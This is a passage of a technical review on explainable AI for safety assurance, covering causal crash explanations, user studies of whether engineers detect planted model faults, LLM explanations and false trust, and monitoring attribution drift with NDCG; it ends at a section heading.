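Recordings of failures after deployment lack the labels that a test set has. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses language models to sort these recordings into categories. The software first discards near-identical frames around the moment of failure. A vision-language model then describes what happened and suggests a cause. A second model groups the suggested causes several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one set of named categories. It then assigns each recording to one or more categories or marks it as an outlier.

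Gupta and colleagues tested the method on recordings of kitchen robot failures whose causes experts had already written down. The suggested cause matched the experts' in 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones. The final categories still included a match for each of the experts' eight. Individual explanations are therefore much less reliable than the overall list, and an accident investigator should not treat the explanation of a single crash as a finding. Another language model judged the agreement in both cases, which adds some uncertainty.

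They also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The resulting categories, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, resemble those that American traffic researchers use. People were driving the cars, so the videos do not show how an automated driving system fails.

The most useful evidence comes from a robot that navigates a simulated office building. The categories included thin protruding objects and featureless walls, so Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with such features. The share of runs that ended in failure fell from 46% to 18%, but only to 34% when the same number of samples was collected evenly throughout the building. Targeting helped more here than it did with HUDD, but this was one robot in one building, and the two experiments measured different things.

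Gupta and colleagues warn that the models can produce plausible but wrong explanations. A video of a car braking too late fits the explanation "insufficient following distance", but it would look much the same if the detector had missed the car ahead for half a second. Engineers have to change one of the suspected causes and run the system again to find out which explanation is right.

### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

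By changing a suspected cause, an engineer can investigate which conditions are enough to reproduce a failure or which changes would have prevented it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first question. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) addresses both and shows that answering one does not automatically answer the other.

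Both papers study a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles on a track. Let A be the set of obstacles in a scene where the car crashed. For any subset S of A, let C(S) be 1 if the same crash happens with only the obstacles in S on the track, and 0 otherwise.

- A sufficient explanation is a set S for which C(S) = 1, but C = 0 for every smaller set that results from leaving out part of S.
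- A necessary explanation is a set N for which C(A without N) = 0, but C stays at 1 if engineers remove only part of N.

In Yaacov and colleagues' example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, so they form a sufficient explanation. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does prevent it, so they form a necessary explanation, although these two obstacles do not cause the crash on their own. The word "necessary" can mislead, since a scene may have several such sets, and removing any one of them prevents the crash. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent this crash, but only trivially, because it is the obstacle the car hits.

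The definitions require the same crash, so if engineers remove an obstacle and the car hits a different one further on, they have found a new failure without explaining the old one. Elimelech and colleagues also exclude obstacles that the car had not detected by the time it crashed, since these cannot have influenced its steering.

Finding these sets takes many simulations, because 15 obstacles have 32,768 possible subsets. Both papers reduce the work by ranking obstacles by their degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle. If obstacles 1 and 3 together form a necessary explanation and neither belongs to a smaller one, each has a responsibility of 1/2. The software estimates these values from random trials and examines the highest-ranked obstacles first.

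Elimelech and colleagues examined 32 crashes and found that the median sufficient explanation contained two to three obstacles, depending on how many were on the track. With 15 obstacles, an exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 simulation runs, while the guided search took 399 and found equally small sets. With six obstacles, the exhaustive search needed fewer runs than the guided search (64 compared with 237).

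Yaacov and colleagues tested necessary explanations on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators. For each crash, they moved only the obstacles named in the explanation to search for a similar scene in which the car does not fail in the same way. With 400 runs per crash, the search always succeeded in the simpler simulator and usually succeeded in the more realistic one, where it did better than both a random search and an earlier method. The new scenes were also closer to the original in almost every setting, so engineers had fewer irrelevant changes to consider.

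The experiments rely on simulations that give the same result every time and let engineers remove each obstacle without affecting the rest of the scene. These conditions rarely hold for real crashes. A necessary explanation also describes a change to the road rather than the car. Manufacturers cannot remove obstacles from their customers' streets, so they have to use the explanation to decide what to change in the controller or where to forbid its use.

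Engineers could apply the same distinction to a cluster from the gaze detector in which the eyelid covers most of the pupil. In the simulator, they can raise the eyelid in the failed images and lower it in images that the network classified correctly, changing nothing else. If raising it corrects 90% of the failures but lowering it causes only 20% of the successes to fail, the eyelid matters in most of these failures but is usually not enough to cause one. The engineers should then look for a second condition, such as dim light. If they relied only on the label "covered pupil" and collected only well-lit pictures of drooping eyelids, the retrained network could still fail on drowsy drivers at night.

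## Testing whether engineers can use the explanations

Clusters, plots and verbal labels save work only if engineers draw the right conclusions from them. Researchers can measure this by giving people models with known faults and counting how many of the faults they find. Good results with students may not hold for assessors.

The assurance argument for the pedestrian detector depends on such a test. Assessors must recognise at least nine in ten of the detectors that rely on crossing stripes, and wrongly suspect at most one in ten of those that don't.

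### A procedure for the test

1. Recruit the people who will do the job, and give them the time, data and training they will have at work.
2. Plant known faults in some of the models, and confirm by experiment that each fault changes the model's behaviour.
3. Include sound models of similar accuracy, and do not tell participants how many models are faulty.
4. Assign participants at random to work with or without the explanations. Give both groups the same images, predictions and accuracy figures.
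5. Ask each participant for a verdict on each model, the fault they suspect and their confidence, before revealing any answers.
6. Record the faults found, the false alarms, the time spent on each model and the confidence in right and wrong verdicts.
7. Decide in advance what result would count as success and how many participants this requires.

The test needs sound models because, without them, an assessor could succeed by rejecting everything. It also needs a group without explanations, since some faults are obvious from the predictions alone. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a test of this kind, in which one group sees explanations of a model with a known bug and a control group sees only its predictions. In another design, participants choose between two models of similar accuracy, one of which has a bug. This is easier than an assessor's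 task because participants can compare the models directly.

Participants should also work under a realistic time limit. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at news organisations and found that they rarely prioritised explainability, often because daily operations came first. Safety engineers may have stronger reasons to study an explanation, but they also work to deadlines.

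The number of participants depends on the claim. If each assessor judges one detector that relies on stripes, 29 correct verdicts out of 29 support, with 95% confidence, the claim that at least nine in ten assessors would find the fault. The calculation is the same as for failure-free tests of a component. If one assessor misses the fault, the test needs 46 assessors. The claim about false alarms needs the same number of verdicts on sound detectors. One assessor who judges 29 detectors cannot replace 29 assessors, because the result would describe only that person.

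A test that compares engineers with and without explanations needs more people when the explanations help less. If 10% of engineers find a certain fault without explanations and 40% find it with them, the test needs about 32 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the explanations raise the rate only to 20%, it needs about 200 in each group.

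### Better detection or a greater readiness to say "sound"

An explanation can make engineers approve more sound models without helping them to tell sound models from faulty ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates these two effects. In this test, a hit is a faulty model that a participant calls faulty, a miss is a faulty model that the participant calls sound, and a false alarm is a sound model that the participant calls faulty. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the two formulas:

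d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1.

The formulas assume that each model arouses some degree of suspicion in an engineer, which varies from case to case but is higher on average for faulty models. The engineer says "faulty" when the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty models and for sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between these averages. A positive c means the engineer leans towards "sound".

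Suppose that engineers judge equal numbers of sound and faulty detectors, without explanations or with one of two tools.

| Group | Faulty models called faulty (H) | Sound models called faulty (F) | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Tool A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Tool B | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 | 67.5% |

Tool A improves detection. Tool B hardly changes d′, but it makes engineers more willing to say "sound". They approve 85% of the sound models instead of 70%, but they now miss half of the faulty ones. A report that left out the faulty models could make Tool B look like an improvement.

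The overall share of correct verdicts can conceal this. If only one detector in ten is faulty, engineers with Tool B are right 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5% of the time, while those with Tool A are right 80% of the time. A manufacturer that compared only these totals would choose Tool B, even though engineers miss more faults with it. Testers should therefore report H and F separately. They also need enough verdicts of each kind, since Z has no finite value at 0% or 100%.

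Benk and Miller applied these measures to 290 people without specialist training. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, while others received output from the language model GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Here, a lower c meant that participants were more willing to say the theme was present. Compared with the group without help, c was 0.19 lower for people who received a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed clearly between the groups.

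The result supports the distinction between detection and readiness, but it does not show that the lower threshold was worse. At baseline, c was 1.16, so participants were strongly inclined to say "absent". The help reduced this inclination but did not reverse it. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task shifted their thresholds just as much. However, all the participants were lay people, and Benk and Miller call for tests with experts.

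### Data scientists and developers looking for planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person's income was high, along with either SHAP plots or the curves of a readable additive model. They had built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as a careless programmer might when filling in missing values.

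On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. This average overstates how much the tools helped, because ten of the 11 participants realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but the researchers had asked them about this directly. Participants detected the four defects hidden in the data itself in only 11 of 44 possible cases. One participant saw the peak at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

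Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it as no less ready for deployment than the others did. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated it favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% accurately described the score in plots of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for plots of the whole model. People with more experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

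The two studies show that people missed defects and overestimated their understanding, but not whether they would have done better or worse without the tools, because every participant worked with the altered data and had some kind of explanation. The survey's nonsensical plots are a useful addition to an ordinary control group, because engineers who reach the same verdict with real and scrambled explanations are not using the content.

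Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, also planted faults. The data described California house prices. Weber altered the income figures for a quarter of the more expensive houses and swapped the labels for longitude and number of households. The swap should have been visible in an explanation, because it made latitude look very important and longitude almost irrelevant. The 21 participants examined the original and altered data with LIME and SHAP. Fourteen were computer science students, and seven worked as developers, data scientists or researchers.

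Two participants found a planted fault with SHAP and one found a fault with LIME. They had rated their understanding of the model, the plausibility of the explanations and their confidence in the model highly. If all 21 used both methods, the detection rates were 9.5% and 4.8%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is to find the true rates at which a result this high or this low would each have a 2.5% chance. For two out of 21, the upper limit p solves

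(1 − p)²¹ + 21p(1 − p)²⁰ + 210p²(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.025,

which gives p ≈ 30.4%. The lower limit is 1.2%. The corresponding range for one out of 21 is 0.1% to 23.8%. The results are incompatible with the idea that most such people would find these faults, but they do not show that SHAP is better than LIME. Weber does not report false alarms and had no group without explanations, so the faults may simply have been hard to find. LIME and SHAP were also not designed specifically for debugging, as Weber points out.

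In an earlier survey of 17 people, Weber found that half of the more experienced respondents saw at least some benefit in LIME and SHAP for finding faults. Weber suggests that experts may use explanations mainly to confirm existing suspicions. A usability test should therefore include faults that participants would not expect.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to an assessor's task. In the study, 54 people were asked to act as quality assurance testers for a company that sells animal-classification models. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of feature attribution, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The study included one sound model and four faulty cases: a model that relied on the background, one trained partly on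 wrong labels, one whose top layer had lost its training, and one given breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants rejected the models that gave wrong answers mostly because they could see that the predicted breed was wrong. Attributions mattered most for the model that relied on image backgrounds.

| Attribution method | Median rating of the sound model | Median rating of the model that relied on backgrounds |
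|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies) | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly preferred the sound model with two of the methods, so the paper's summary overstates their failure to identify defective models using attributions. Some still recommended the faulty model, although most said that the attributions did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for both models. All participants saw attributions, so the study cannot measure how much these helped beyond the predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people may rely less on predicted labels in tasks they know nothing about. A wrong ventilator setting, for example, may be harder for many people to notice than a wrong dog breed.

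### People who did better with help

Heatmaps have helped people whose jobs involve visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, a shift of factory workers at Siemens looked for defects in 200 pictures of electronic products. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. All participants saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect or of the areas most relevant to the score.

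| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| False alarms | 4.8% | 0.4% | 32.2% | 22.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers found more defects, raised fewer false alarms and took no longer. Almost three-quarters of those with heatmaps outperformed the AI system working alone. The false-alarm rates follow from the accuracy figures that Senoner and colleagues report, which average the accuracy on sound and defective items.

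The radiologists whom Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of post-hoc explanations improved in a different way. With heatmaps, they raised fewer false alarms while finding the same share of lesions, so they did become better at telling X-rays with lesions from those without. But they also overruled fewer of the system's errors. They had become readier to follow the system, which helped because it was usually right. With a less accurate system, the same tendency could have lowered their accuracy.

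The workers and radiologists were judging products and X-rays, whereas an engineer has to judge the model itself. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested a task closer to the engineer's in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They asked 15 computer science students to describe where an image model failed, for example at recognising broccoli when it was on pizza. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 images. Each group came from one of two clustering programs, DOMINO or PLANESPOT, or contained randomly chosen errors.

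Nobody had planted these failures, so Johnson and colleagues checked the descriptions against new images. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its usual accuracy for that object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Students were right 73% of the time with DOMINO, 49% with PLANESPOT and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant.

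Unlike the demonstrations of HUDD and similar tools, this study provides direct evidence that a good clustering program can help people find real weaknesses in a model. It also shows that about a quarter of the conclusions people draw from even the better program are wrong. The study does not show how many weaknesses the students missed, because nobody knows how many the model had.

### Explanations of a language model's answers

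Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which may persuade people whether or not the answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reviews earlier evidence of overreliance, the tendency to accept an AI system's output when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with AI recommendations, correct or not. Kim and colleagues found the same for language models' explanations, but people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies.

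Palod and colleagues chose a task in which people would need the explanation. They recruited high school graduates and showed each of them eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five conditions:

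- the answer alone;
- the answer with the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering;
- the answer with a summary of that trace;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which argued that it was correct;
- the answer with arguments for and against it.

With one-sided explanations, participants accepted 66.0% of the answers, compared with 57.3% when they saw the answer alone. With arguments for and against, they accepted the same share as with the answer alone, but 60.4% of their judgements were correct, compared with 53.8%. The table also gives d′ and c, calculated from the acceptance rates. A hit here is a rejected wrong answer, so a higher c means that participants were more willing to accept answers.

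| Condition | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

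Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their figures, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group without explanations, although they state that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased it compared with the answer alone. They concede this result in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. One-sided explanations led people to accept more of the wrong answers (58.0%, compared with 54.2% without explanations), but also many more of the correct ones, so false trust fell.

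Measured by d′, every kind of explanation improved people's ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and reasoning traces improved it slightly more than arguments for and against did. This contradicts the paper's claim that only arguments for and against improved this ability. The advantage of the two-sided format is that it did not make people more willing to accept answers, which matters when accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one.

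These differences may also be due to chance. Each condition had about 200 judgements. If these were all independent, the 95% range would be about −3 to +16 percentage points for the gain in correct judgements from two-sided arguments, and about −1 to +18 points for the rise in acceptance with one-sided explanations. Judgements by the same person are probably related, which would make the true ranges wider. The main text gives no significance tests for these comparisons.

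The participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They rated one-sided explanations as helpful in 83.0% of cases, more often than any other kind. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful.

A study of code review shows that a test can establish little if the AI system is always right. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine changes to real software. The language model GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change. Participants saw some recommendations alone, some with written feedback, and some with feedback and detailed explanations linked to lines of code.

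| Information shown | Average trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| With feedback | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| With feedback and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Trust was highest with the detailed explanations, but agreement was highest with feedback alone. The differences between these two conditions were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives developers more to object to. All the comments doubting the AI's reasoning came from people who saw the detailed explanations.

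Every AI recommendation matched what had happened to the code change in the original project. Participants who followed the AI without reading the code would have scored 100%, and those whose objections led them to a different verdict were marked wrong. The study therefore measured trust and agreement, not the ability to detect faults. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment with flawed recommendations. They also found an error in their program for assigning tasks, which made some code changes more likely to appear in certain conditions.

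### Design choices with some support

In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who used plots of a readable additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly than people who used SHAP plots of an opaque model. They also found the work less demanding and were more sceptical of the model when the researchers had scrambled the plots. The two models were about equally accurate. Caruana, one of the researchers, helped to develop this kind of additive model, but the team had registered these comparisons before analysing the data. The survey used tabular data about people, so the advantage may not carry over to images.

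Engineers could also receive evidence without a recommended verdict. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those without help. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation, and were no more accurate overall. The extra time might be worthwhile for an approval that needs an independent opinion. Two-sided arguments take less time and deserve a larger trial, preferably with engineers who can also run the model.

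Engineers also need to know how common a suspicious pattern is. One practitioner interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) said that a few bad heatmaps are not enough to tell a real pattern from noise. Another could not measure how much the cases they had found mattered across the whole data set.

A tool could help with this by showing cases that contradict a hypothesis, as Johnson and colleagues recommend. In their study, a description that fitted most of the images in a cluster was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were right, about the same as the 61% for all clusters from the two programs. The programs select images with many errors, so a cluster may contain the model's failures on broccoli and leave out its successes. Some participants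 asked to see more images.

More than one engineer should look at each cluster. Johnson and colleagues showed every cluster to three people. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters from the two programs, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Engineers who work separately and then compare notes would have several hypotheses to test, whereas a single engineer might stop at the first plausible one.

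## Keeping explanations valid when the data or the model changes

A trial with assessors, like every accuracy figure and heatmap in an assurance case, is evidence only about the models and conditions it covered. After approval, drivers buy different glasses, hospitals change their treatments and developers retrain their networks. A single strong claim can take 30,000 tests, so engineers need to know which evidence is no longer valid after a change, rather than repeat every test.

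### Four kinds of change

One formula helps to separate the changes:

accuracy = Σ p(x) × q(x)

Here p(x) is the share of inputs of kind x, and q(x) is the probability that the model's output for such an input is correct. Drift in the inputs changes p. A change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes q, even though the model's outputs stay the same. Retraining changes q because the outputs change. A change in the conditions of use may make the old accuracy inadequate even if p and q stay the same.

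Suppose the gaze network is correct on 97% of photographs without tinted glasses and 80% of those with them. If 5% of drivers wear tinted glasses, its overall accuracy is 96.2%. If the share rises to 30%, accuracy drops to 91.9%. The accuracy for each group still holds, so engineers can recalculate the overall figure without running a new test. They need new tests only if drivers start to wear something that was missing from the test set, such as mirrored glasses. Heatmaps of the old photographs remain valid because the network has not changed, but a global explanation that averages over all drivers has to be recomputed for the new mix.

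When the relation between photographs and their correct labels changes, for example because a new car design moves the camera, the existing labels go out of date. Test results for the affected photographs are then no longer valid, and someone has to label new photographs. An explanation that highlights the pupil is still faithful to the network, but the engineers can no longer rely on their earlier judgement that the network uses the pupil sensibly.

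Retraining has nearly the opposite effect. The stored photographs and their labels remain correct, so engineers can reuse any that did not guide the retraining. But the accuracy figures, heatmaps and root-cause clusters describe the old version. The faithfulness checks also apply only to the old version, because a heatmap method that passes the randomisation test on one network can fail it on another. The results of a trial with assessors may still apply if the new version has similar faults and the assessors see the same kind of explanation, but someone has to justify this.

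The conditions of use can change even when the camera, the network and the drivers stay the same. For example, a car maker that has used the gaze detector to sound a warning may now want to use it to decide whether a driver is ready to take over from an automated system. An error rate that was acceptable for a warning may be far too high for this decision, and the context in the assurance case no longer describes the product. New uses also tend to bring new inputs; people in an automated car, for instance, probably look at their phones more.

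Engineers can detect drift in the inputs without labels, but they need fresh labels to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. They normally know about retraining because they ordered it, unless a supplier updates a model without telling them. They may learn that a model is being used for a new purpose only if they ask their customers.

### Monitoring attributions with a ranking score

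Some engineers also monitor attributions, on the reasoning that a model deserves a closer look if it starts to rely on different features. Amazon offers a monitor of this kind in SageMaker, its service for building and running models. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, explains the calculation. The software computes an overall SHAP score for each feature on the training data and again on live data, then compares the two rankings with a score called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain):

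DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

The feature in position i is fᵢ in the training ranking and f′ᵢ in the live ranking. In both sums, a(f) is the attribution of feature f in the training data. The divisor is 1 for the first position, 1.585 for the second and 2 for the third, so the top of the ranking counts most. A score of 1 means the order has not changed.

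Suppose that features A, B and C have training attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the live order is C, A, B. Then

DCG = 0.2/1 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.3/2 = 0.665,

iDCG = 0.5/1 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.789,

and the score is 0.665/0.789 ≈ 0.84. SageMaker raises an alert below 0.90, so this change would trigger one. The table gives the result for every possible order.

| Live order | NDCG | Alert? |
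|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | No |
| A, C, B | 0.98 | No |
| B, A, C | 0.91 | No |
| B, C, A | 0.86 | Yes |
| C, A, B | 0.84 | Yes |
| C, B, A | 0.81 | Yes |

The lowest possible score here is 0.81, so a reader who takes 0.84 to mean "84% unchanged" will badly underestimate the change. In AWS's example, a university admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for an exam score, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. The live data reverses this ranking, and the score is 0.69.

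A threshold of 0.90 can miss important changes. In the table, A and B can swap places without an alert. If the training attributions are nearly equal, say 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, even a complete reversal of the ranking scores 0.97. A feature that had no influence in training can also become the second most important without an alert. If we add a feature D to the table with a training attribution of zero, and it ranks second in the live data, the score is 0.93. D could be a text marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays and the training hospitals did not.

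The formula uses only the order of the live attributions, not their size, so if A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.98 and the order stays the same, the score remains 1. Engineers who use NDCG should therefore also plot the attributions. They can choose a threshold by experiment, for example by adding tinted glasses to more and more simulated photographs until accuracy drops below the requirement, and noting the score at that point. If the score has hardly moved, NDCG is not suitable for monitoring this change.

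AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* confirms that SageMaker logs a violation when the score is less than 0.9. SageMaker evaluates all the features together, so the log entry doesn't include the name of the feature that moved, and engineers have to look it up. The wording is also confusing, because the sample entry describes a drift of 0.76 as one that "exceeds" the threshold of 0.9, although the score has fallen below it.

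Amazon closed the monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, but existing customers can still use it. Others can implement the formula in a few lines of code. For an image-processing network, they would first have to sum the attributions over named regions, such as the pupil, the eyelid and the background, because a ranking of single pixels would be meaningless.

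### A false alarm and a missed failure

An alert does not mean that the model has become less accurate. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with a model that adds two numbers, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data the ranges are the other way round. To make this concrete, let x₁ be the hours a patient waits in an emergency department, x₂ the hours of treatment, and the output the length of the whole visit. The hospital now has longer waits and shorter treatments, but the sum is as correct as before and has the same distribution. (The paper describes that distribution as uniform between 1 and 3. It is actually triangular, with a peak at 2, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

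If the attributions are simply x₁ and x₂, as in the paper, their training averages are 0.5 and 1.5. The live ranking is reversed, so the score is

(0.5 + 1.5/1.585) / (1.5 + 0.5/1.585) ≈ 0.80,

and SageMaker's threshold would produce an alert about a model with nothing wrong with it. An engineer who measured each attribution from the training average would get a different result. The attributions would then be x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5. Ignoring signs, both average 0.25 in training and 1.0 in the live data. Two equal features cannot change places in any way that matters to the formula, so the score is 1. Whether the hospital gets an alert depends on the baseline, which is one more reason to record it.

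The more dangerous case is a model that loses accuracy while its NDCG score stays at 1. The pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose a hospital ends this practice. The model and the patients' records on admission stay the same, so the attributions don't change and NDCG remains exactly 1. But of 1,000 asthma patients whom the model expects to survive, perhaps 20 died under the old practice and 80 die under the new one, so the model's accuracy for this group falls from 98% to 92%.

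Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, whichever formula is used. If the right answers change but the model and inputs do not, a monitor built on attributions cannot detect it. Detecting this change requires new outcomes or labels.

A small labelled sample is often enough to catch a large drop in accuracy. Suppose engineers label 100 randomly chosen photographs from the gaze detector each month and investigate if it gets eight or more wrong. They would investigate in about 5% of months if accuracy were still 95.95%, and in about 79% if it had fallen to 90%. Small drops are much harder to detect, and the engineers would need about 2,900 photographs to have a similar chance of noticing a fall to 95%. Hospitals also have to wait for outcomes, such as deaths within 30 days, so some patients will be treated on the basis of an outdated model before anyone can tell that it has become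 less accurate.

### Explanation shift and explanations of drift

*Explanation Shift* (2023) compares the whole distribution of SHAP values before and after a change, whereas NDCG reduces each feature to one average. In one experiment, the target was the product of two features plus a little noise, and the model was a set of boosted decision trees. The researchers drew 50,000 samples each from the old and new data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, detected the change when applied to the SHAP values but not when applied to each input feature separately.

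A simplified gaze example shows how this can happen. Let x₁ be +1 if the head is turned right and −1 if it is turned left, and let x₂ record in the same way where the eyes point relative to the head. A model that outputs x₁ × x₂ gives +1 when head and eyes turn the same way, so that the driver is looking far to one side, and −1 when they cancel out. Suppose that all four combinations are equally common in training. Neither feature on its own then says anything about the output, and the Shapley formula splits the product equally:

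φ₁ = φ₂ = ½ × x₁ × x₂.

Suppose that drivers on the road always turn their head and eyes together, but half of the heads and half of the eyes still point left. A test on either feature alone finds no change. But the SHAP values, which were +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, are now always +0.5. NDCG would also miss this change, because the average absolute value of each attribution is still 0.5.

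The engineers could have noticed this change more easily by watching the model's outputs, which are now always +1. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* explains why a shift in the outputs always involves a shift in the explanations. SHAP values add up to the output minus a fixed baseline, so if two outputs differ, at least one SHAP value must differ too. The explanations can also shift when the outputs do not, as in the emergency department. Monitoring explanations can therefore catch every change that monitoring outputs can, and it shows which features are involved, but it also raises more alarms about harmless changes.

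Large samples make alarms about harmless shifts more likely. At the 5% level, a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap of 0.8 percentage points between the distributions with 50,000 inputs on each side, but only a gap of at least 7.7 points with 500 on each side. In a busy service, the test will nearly always find a statistically significant shift, so engineers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

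Engineers can explain drift from the data alone, without using the deployed model. For a network that estimates gaze, they could train a second classifier to tell last year's photographs from this year's, then compute explanations for that classifier. If its heatmaps highlight the lenses of people's glasses, they indicate that eyewear has changed, which the engineers can check by counting. But this doesn't show whether the change affects the gaze network. Explanation shift, a change in the gaze network's own explanations, shows that the network is responding differently, but not whether the cause is glasses, lighting or a dirty camera lens.

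Checks on the photographs and on the network's attributions are therefore most useful together. If the photographs have changed but the attributions have not, the change may be something the network ignores, such as the colour of the seats. This is usually fine, but the network may be ignoring something it now ought to use. If both have changed, the change in the photographs may have caused the change in the attributions, and the engineers can test this by adding the new glasses to old photographs.

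The published examples above are deliberately simple, and real data can be harder to interpret. In Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray study, the heatmaps shifted in no consistent direction. A hospital could therefore treat such a shift as a reason to label some new X-rays, but not as evidence that accuracy had risen or fallen.

### Retrained models with the same accuracy

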